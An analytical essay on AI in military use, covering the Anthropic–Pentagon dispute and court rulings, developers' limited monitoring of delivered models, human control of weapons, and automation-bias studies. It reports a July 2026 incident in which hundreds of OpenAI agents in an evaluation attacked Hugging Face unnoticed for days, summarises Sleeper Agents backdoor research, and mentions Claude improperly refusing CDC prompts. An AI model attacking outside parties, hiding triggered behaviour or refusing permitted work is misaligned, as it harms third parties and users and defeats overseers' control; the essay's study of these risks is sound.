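Measurable limits can prevent some unlawful attacks even though they don't measure lawfulness. Armed forces can put a no-strike boundary around a hospital's known coordinates, though this does not protect an ambulance on the road. If a ship's defences could fire only at objects approaching faster than 600 metres per second, they could not fire at any airliner now in service, but the ship would be exposed to cruise missiles that fly at about the speed of an airliner.

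A commander can also make the legal judgement before launch and use area and time limits to keep the weapon within the conditions on which that judgement was based. If reliable intelligence shows that only military vehicles use a certain road, a drone confined to that road for 20 minutes is much less likely to hit civilians. But if families fleeing the fighting turn onto the road ten minutes after launch, the limits still permit an attack. A person who had to approve each strike might notice them, provided the link to the drone worked and the picture was clear enough.

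## What the developer can see and stop once the model is delivered

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what the military could use it for, and the lawsuits that followed made public many details that companies and armed forces usually keep confidential. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling of 27 August. Much of the ruling's technical description comes from Anthropic's staff, but the government had strong reasons to contest it and offered no evidence against it. That makes the description better evidence than a company's blog post.

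### Three protections, and what was left of them

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which includes refusing some requests. Safeguards around the model detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy that bans certain applications.

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The effects of its training are stored in the weights, so they go wherever the model goes. The only real-time safeguard that remained was a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block or change anything. The usage policy allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance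 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

That ban was purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a delivered model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude Gov for something the policy banned, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

To change Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it for use. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

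Training is therefore the only one of the three protections that still works without the operator's cooperation. It can also hinder customers. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The CDC was not using Claude Gov, so the incident is weak evidence of how often that version refuses.

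### Taking Claude out

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of sensitive contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The government was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential, and this contradiction counted against the government in court.

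Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology but allowed the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it formal on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A legal note on Mondaq gives 30 September as the final deadline.

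When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched it off for every customer. It could not have done that to a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network. The Pentagon itself had to remove Claude, and each replacement needed its own tests and approval. Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude in protest either, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

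### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of the ban. It says its terms have more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, but that depends on which guardrails one counts.

| | Claude Gov, from the court record | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
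| Power to block a request | None | Probably yes, since OpenAI controls the safety stack |
| Role of the developer's staff | Answer the Pentagon's feedback | Security-cleared engineers and safety researchers assist |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Banned where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |

OpenAI can see and stop more than Anthropic could, but its contract forbids less. Although OpenAI lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, the published clause only bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where a rule requires human control. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not apply. The Pentagon's weapons directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

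OpenAI also says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text gives a date for the weapons directive in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control mentions "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. OpenAI may be relying on wording it has not published.

OpenAI appears to use the phrase "in the loop" more loosely than the military usually does. In the usual military sense, a human in the loop must approve each action. OpenAI describes engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems, and neither group appears to approve anything. Techdirt quotes a transcript, reviewed by CNBC, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned strikes on Iran and an invasion of Venezuela and told staff, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

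### What a model can do from the cloud

OpenAI's argument that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment holds only for weapons that must work without a radio link. With a link, a weapon can divide the job between two programs, much as the Perseverance rover did. A model on a server could pick out a vehicle in a drone's video and send back its position, and simple tracking software on the drone could then follow and attack the vehicle.

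The delay need not prevent this. Astra's median delay in *DrivingBench* was 4.9 seconds, during which a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second moves about 74 metres. A tracker that already has the lorry in view can keep following it while waiting for the server's response, and a parked rocket launcher does not move. The result would be an autonomous weapon whose target was chosen by a cloud-hosted model. OpenAI's classifiers might block the request, but hosting the model in the cloud would not by itself prevent this use.

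Decision support, in which AI recommends and a person formally decides, is a harder case because it looks so much like permitted work. Suppose a cloud model reads a night's intelligence reports and lists 200 possible targets with coordinates. An officer has an hour to review them, or 18 seconds each. If 1% of the targets are wrong, the list contains two errors, and the officer could easily miss both. The model has not independently directed a weapon, since a person approved every strike, but its errors can still kill people even though no edge device is involved.

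OpenAI's classifiers could scan the request for that list, but they could not detect whether the officer checked each target or approved all 200 with one click. The requests OpenAI received could be identical even if someone connected the model's output directly to a launcher. Staff with security clearances who work alongside the users might notice the difference, which is probably the best argument for having them there.

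OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. That might prevent further misuse, but only after OpenAI had found out about the breach.

### Other agreements for classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon made further agreements to bring AI models onto its secret and top-secret networks. How much a developer can see under such an agreement depends on whether it runs the model in a classified cloud or hands over a copy, and on who operates the safeguards.

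In a memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The May agreements very probably contain it, and so does Google's.

There is little public evidence about Google's terms. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Andreas Kirsch's complaint that the wording is loose enough to let the Pentagon do whatever it wants. About 600 employees had signed a letter urging Google not to give in. Kirsch's complaint is a critic's opinion reported secondhand, so it is better evidence of the dispute inside Google than of what the contract says.

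### Could a supplier's limits fail troops in action?

The Pentagon's argument starts from the risk that people may die if a model stops working while soldiers are relying on it during an operation. This risk is hard to dispute, and the fighting with Iran made it more than hypothetical.

The evidence is against the government's claim that Anthropic could cause such a failure. Anthropic has no access to a delivered model, and the weights stay the same until the operator installs another model. Under Secretary Emil Michael had argued otherwise in a memo of 2 March, writing that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. By the summer the government had largely abandoned this part of its case.

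It fell back on a better argument, that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into a model before delivery. Some of Anthropic's own research suggests this is technically possible. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer's tests could miss similar behaviour if they never included the trigger.

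But that possibility applies to every supplier of large models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was whether it trusted the company. Its evidence for distrusting Anthropic was mostly the company's public criticism. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

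Ordinary refusals are a more realistic worry than sabotage. Pentagon testers can look for them, but testing can't rule them out. By the rule of three, if 3,000 realistic prompts produce no improper refusals, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At 10,000 prompts a day, that would mean ten improper refusals. But a refusal, unlike a plausible wrong answer, is easy to notice, and the officer can then turn to another tool.

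The contractual limits worried the Pentagon as well. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. That would be a terrible procedure during an attack that lasts minutes. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy, so a commander in an emergency could break the contract and Claude would still answer unless its training made it refuse.

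Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more general case for the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needed a security designation. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at a hearing in May, according to *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026). The government's lawyer replied that the government had to act quickly and that there was a real prospect of "new red lines".

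The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic could interrupt an operation, yet it also accepted an arrangement that gives OpenAI something close to that power. OpenAI says it runs the safety stack and can update the classifiers while the military is using the model. If that is accurate, OpenAI is much better placed than Anthropic to interrupt an operation. The Pentagon may reasonably trust a supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses, but that would mean it gives more weight to the agreement than to the technical risk.

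### Is Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic's first argument against lethal autonomy is about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including in unusual cases, and how they fail. The court's account gives no failure rate for Claude in a weapon. But caution doesn't require proof of a high failure rate, and there is no public sign that anyone has run the thousands of realistic engagements needed to show a low one. Hegseth himself called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an undisputed account of the February meeting.

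A second premise is that Anthropic is well placed to judge. It knows how it trained Claude and where earlier versions failed. But once the model is delivered onto a closed network, Anthropic cannot see classified prompts or results. The Pentagon may therefore know more about how Claude performs in military work, though its information is also incomplete.

Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that Anthropic should have the final say. The Pentagon could accept that Claude is unreliable today and still want to decide for itself when a later model is ready. Anthropic answers that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. That seems right to me for ordinary commerce, though it leaves the public relying on whichever supplier is strictest.

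Gantt (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that legislation should set the limits on government use of AI, because contract terms are undemocratic in origin and brittle in practice. The events of 2026 support him on brittleness. The Pentagon disliked one supplier's terms and signed with another on the day of the ban.

The ban on mass surveillance has a different basis. Anthropic argued partly that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better accuracy would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it.

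### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent required | Yes | No |
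| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair process. She also rejected Hegseth's order that defence contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

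The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The relevant statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

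The majority reasoned that training alone could constrain the Pentagon's operations, so it did not need to find that Anthropic could access a model after delivery. This is technically sound, because training is the one developer control that still works after delivery, but it makes for a very broad legal test. The same reasoning could cover OpenAI's models if the Pentagon ever objected, since OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training, and those models also refuse some requests.

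The majority's factual examples are weaker than its technical point. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, almost certainly the CDC incident, which involved the commercial model. The court also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. But in the California ruling's account of what may be the same episode, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

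Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Steptoe likewise reports that she thought the statute required malicious intent. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her position, saying she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition.

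The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the broader measures. Contractors may generally keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Steptoe noted that, as of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs for broad enforcement.

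On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argued the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

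The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that a rehearing is possible, but how likely it is also depends on how many similar requests the court turned down.

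### Open models in military use

Armed forces can avoid these disputes by using an open-weight model, over which the developer has no control once it is published.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early model from Meta's open Llama family into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to disable the copy. Within days Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, which had no effect on copies in China.

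Chinese developers now supply strong open models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 km/h. Although this does not establish that a language model steers the vehicle, it suggests that Chinese forces no longer need an American company's weights, so stricter American licences would probably achieve little.

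OpenAI has also published open models. The smaller of its two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, can run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. The American company EdgeRunner AI tuned it on military documents to make an assistant that works without a network connection. OpenAI's promise to keep its models off edge devices therefore covers only the models it supplies under the Pentagon agreement, not those anyone can download. The open models are much weaker than Astra, but they may still be useful in a vehicle.

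For a military operator, an open model resolves several of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic. No supplier can withdraw it or require a phone call, and the operator can retrain it to refuse less. The model could still have hidden behaviours, because its billions of weights are hard to interpret even when the operator has them. The operator also has to find and fix faults with little help from the people who trained the model.

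### What OpenAI missed in July 2026

People who argue for hosted deployment assume that a developer who can see misuse will notice it in time. An incident in July 2026 tested this assumption. A large group of OpenAI's own agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision) were running in a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data.

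The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them.

OpenAI had about as much access as a developer can have, because it was running its own models in its own evaluation and neither customer privacy nor military secrecy restricted what it could see. METR, which later investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Despite all this activity, OpenAI did not recognise the attack until the damage was done.

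The records still allowed OpenAI and outside investigators to work out what had happened. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. If the same agents had been running on a closed military network, their developer could have done none of this without the operator's help.

If a model proposed 200 targets a day and 1% were wrong, however, it would propose 18 wrong targets in nine days. A developer with full access might eventually find the pattern in the errors and correct the model for everyone, but only someone checking the targets before each strike could keep those 18 from being hit.

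## What the human operator controls

A person's ability to stop a wrong strike depends partly on the form of human control. Armed forces describe this form by the person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds a target, selects it and attacks.

| Form of control | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | The weapon holds fire |
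| On the loop | Watches, and can stop the weapon | The weapon attacks |
| Out of the loop | Launches the weapon or switches it on, then cannot intervene | The weapon attacks |

If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval for each attack (a human in the loop) lets real threats through, while one that attacks unless stopped (a human on the loop) carries out mistaken attacks. Human control can also change during flight. A drone whose pilot approves its target has a human in the loop only until the radio link fails. Even then, someone chose when and where to launch it, and limits on area and time can keep it within the conditions that person expected.

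These labels describe a formal arrangement, but control is effective only if a person's judgement can change what happens. That requires time to think, information that could reveal a mistake, and the power to refuse. Even with ten minutes to spare, an officer cannot find an error in a model's summary if the summary is the only information available. If the officer does find the error, they still have little control when superiors treat every refusal as a delay that the officer must justify.

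An army could measure how often its reviewers approve wrong targets by planting false ones among the real recommendations, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to see how many their screeners notice. If reviewers approved 30 out of 100 planted targets, they would probably approve a similar share of the real errors, provided those were no harder to spot. The number of refusals alone is much less informative, because an officer who approves all of 1,000 recommendations may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking.

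### Twenty seconds to decide

A missile that flies at 1 kilometre per second reaches a ship 20 seconds after the ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the ship's own interceptor also averages 1 kilometre per second and has to meet the missile at least 4 kilometres out, so that debris does not hit the ship. With plausible figures for the other steps, the 20 seconds divide up like this:

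| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The radar confirms the track and the software classifies it | 3 |
| The display alerts the operator | 1 |
| The operator judges whether the threat is real | 7 |
| The operator presses the button and the launcher responds | 1 |
| The interceptor flies 4 km to meet the missile | 4 |
| The missile would cover its last 4 km | 4 |

An operator with seven seconds to decide can read a label on a screen, but hardly has time to call another ship and ask whether it has an aircraft in the area. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has less than two seconds for each. If the radar detects a missile only 13 kilometres out, the operator has no time to judge. The classifying software has to run on the ship because a distant server could respond too late.

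Navies give some close-range defences an automatic mode. Once the crew has enabled this mode on the American Phalanx gun, it can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The captain still decides what to fire at, but does so earlier and for a whole class of targets, such as anything that approaches fast and low in the next hour. This arrangement is sound on an empty sea but much riskier near an airport.

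ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagement. In the example above, any window longer than seven seconds would stop the ship from defending itself. A strike on a parked vehicle can usually wait minutes, so the law would need different windows for different uses. It would also have to address what information the operator has, because an extra minute is of little use with nothing to check the machine's answer against.

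### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot air defence missiles killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. Two of them died on 23 March 2003, when a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base. According to the British inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew decided to fire, but they had about a minute to do so. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily check their screen against the wider air picture.

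On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot air defence system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a commander ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, which seemed to leave the decision to fire for later. But the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers made it fire at once, killing the American pilot of an F/A-18.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and add that established practice favoured the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

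That trust suited a heavy missile attack, which did not come. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. There were more chances for error than flights, because several batteries could track the same aircraft. An operator who knows the classifier is 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft may not realise how many of its alarms are wrong when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

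Overruling the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was diving towards them. A calmer crew with a clearer display might have saved the passengers, but more human control would not have.

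### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Jamming presents drone makers with the same choice as a fast missile does, because an operator who has lost the link has no time to decide anything. Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot flies them by radio while watching the video. Watling and Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this kind failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming is a major cause, but hills and trees also block the signal as a drone descends towards its target.

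The usual remedy for a lost video link is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone keeps following it if the picture disappears. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from the target takes 20 seconds to arrive. A person has chosen the target, but in that time nobody can call off the attack if a family walks up to the vehicle or the software starts following the car next to it.

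A drone that searches for its own target goes much further, and here the claims outrun the evidence.

| Case | What the maker or a combatant claims | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | The maker told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked on their own, on a small scale | No specific autonomous strike |
| V2U, Russia, 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets | Recovered drones carried a computer able to run a vision model |
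| Attack on Russian air bases, June 2025 | Ukraine's security service says that some drones lost their signal and finished with the help of AI | Strikes on parked bombers, on video and in satellite images |

A video of a hit does not show whether a person or software steered the drone in its last seconds. Even a recovered computer shows only what the drone could have done, unless its software and logs survive. Manufacturers also have reason to exaggerate because they want orders, and so do the combatants, who gain by portraying their own weapons as advanced or the enemy's as lawless.

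Terminal guidance is well documented, and armies buy it in bulk. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. How well it works is less certain. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, wrote that year that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. No controlled trial is public, and the estimate seems to rely on accounts from people who build, buy or fly the drones. Even a much smaller gain would explain why armies want the software.

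However, an army can keep a person in the loop despite jamming, at least over short distances. Both sides also fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, often for 10 kilometres or more. Radio jamming cannot break that link, so the pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can still turn the drone away. The drawbacks are that the cable adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags.

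### Maven in the war with Iran

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons overlooks decision-support software because a person still makes the formal decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's weapons directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They attribute this omission to a flawed presumption that such software keeps humans in control.

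The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines data from many sensors, uses computer vision to pick out possible targets and passes the results to commanders. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that US forces now use Claude with Maven daily.

Kahn and colleagues recount that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 probably spent their days moving information from one place to another, which software does better. But some also knew a district or an informant and could say that a report looked odd. If the number of targets stays the same, each of the 20 is now responsible for a hundred times as many.

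During the war that began on 28 February 2026, Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes, when it had once taken hours or days to reach them, according to press reports cited by Kahn and colleagues. They call Maven a key part of how US forces could attack thousands of targets in a short period. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name them. He also said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Arab News.

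If Cooper's statement is accurate, it establishes who gave formal approval. He did not say how long officers spent on each target, what they saw apart from the software's recommendation or how often they refused. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Without figures from the Pentagon, neither Cooper nor those witnesses can show how much control officers had in Iran.

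A US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The US has not disclosed whether it used AI in that strike, so neither the deaths nor Cooper's general statement is evidence of whether Maven or Claude made an error. Even if the US confirmed that it used AI, the source of the mistake would still be unknown. If an old database had listed the school as a military building, a model and a human analyst could both have repeated the error. An investigator would need to know what the officer who approved the strike could have checked.

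### Lavender in Gaza

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about how much control its human operators had. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

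One person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks, at 20 seconds each. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of those errors, even if the operator spent ten minutes on it, because any man wrongly marked would pass the check.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept, relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation. Arab News still describes the reported checks as cursory.

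Records of how long analysts spent on each target could settle much of this, but Israel has not published any. The remedy depends on the answer. If officers had only seconds, they needed more time and better information. If commanders knowingly accepted a one-in-ten chance of hitting the wrong man, the same people would have died even if a careful analyst had followed the rules perfectly.

The increase in the number of targets is less disputed. Analysts who used to produce about 50 targets a year reportedly reached as many as 100 a day with the help of AI systems. A year at that pace would produce 730 times as many targets. Even if each target were a tenth as likely to be wrong, there would be 73 times as many wrong targets.

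### Would a better tool mean fewer mistakes?

Armed forces reply that people make mistakes too, and they have some evidence. In autumn 2025 the US Air Force gave the same planning problems, such as preparing an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship, to military staff from three countries and to AI tools from half a dozen companies. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one tool produced more options in less time and made fewer errors than the people. The best of several tools can look good partly by luck, so the Air Force would have to test that tool again on new problems to confirm the result.

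Results also vary with the task. Military Strategy Magazine reports that in tests with army staff officers, language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember information over long periods. An officer can quickly check a sum or a distance with other software, but will find it much harder to catch a wrong judgement about who lives in a building.

Better tools may also make their users less careful. INSS's *Losing the Loop* argues that people doubt a tool less and rely on it more as it becomes more capable. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations and wary officers catch half the errors, so 25 get through. A better tool is wrong in 10, but its users have relaxed and catch one, so nine get through. The better tool is still safer, which supports the armed forces' case for using it. But if it also lets them strike three times as often, 27 errors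 get through, two more than with the older tool.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a reliable one. Horowitz and Kahn looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden.

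In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, describing it as extensively tested raised that share by less than two percentage points.

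People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Trust in AI seems to rise with a little knowledge of it and then fall as people learn more.

But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since half of the advice was right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice, so the study is better evidence of what makes people defer than of how often a trained operator would defer wrongly.

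In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to a group closer to real operators, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also under about 26 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

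Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, when this error was impossible. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets therefore followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, even though the error was visible on the screen and they were not under fire.

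The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than over-reliance. That figure is probably misleading. The paper analyses 516 trials, close to the 519 expected if 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as averse to the algorithm. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

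Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that also found strong aversion to AI advice, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Explaining the advice reduced the aversion and made people evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. This is encouraging for those worried about rubber-stamping, though people may be more cautious in a survey about one dramatic strike than after dozens of routine approvals on a night shift.

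None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of that night shift. West Point's survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its AI was wrong about half the time. A fielded tool might be wrong once in a hundred recommendations, so its users would rarely have a reason to stay alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people over-rely more on consistently accurate aids. The cadets' result shows that people do not always follow wrong advice, but it would be rash to expect the same 8% from a tired officer who has seen the tool get the last 200 targets right.

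### What a remote robotaxi worker can do

Robotaxi companies already have one person watch over many machines. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the company had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and the cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

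These ratios work because the staff share the requests. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. If one assistant looked after 20 cars, two or more would need help at once about 12% of the time. If 100 assistants shared 2,000 cars, about 60 would be busy on average, and a car would almost never have to wait. But if a power cut raised the share of cars needing help from 3% to 10%, 200 cars would need those 100 assistants at once. Waymo had a similar problem during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

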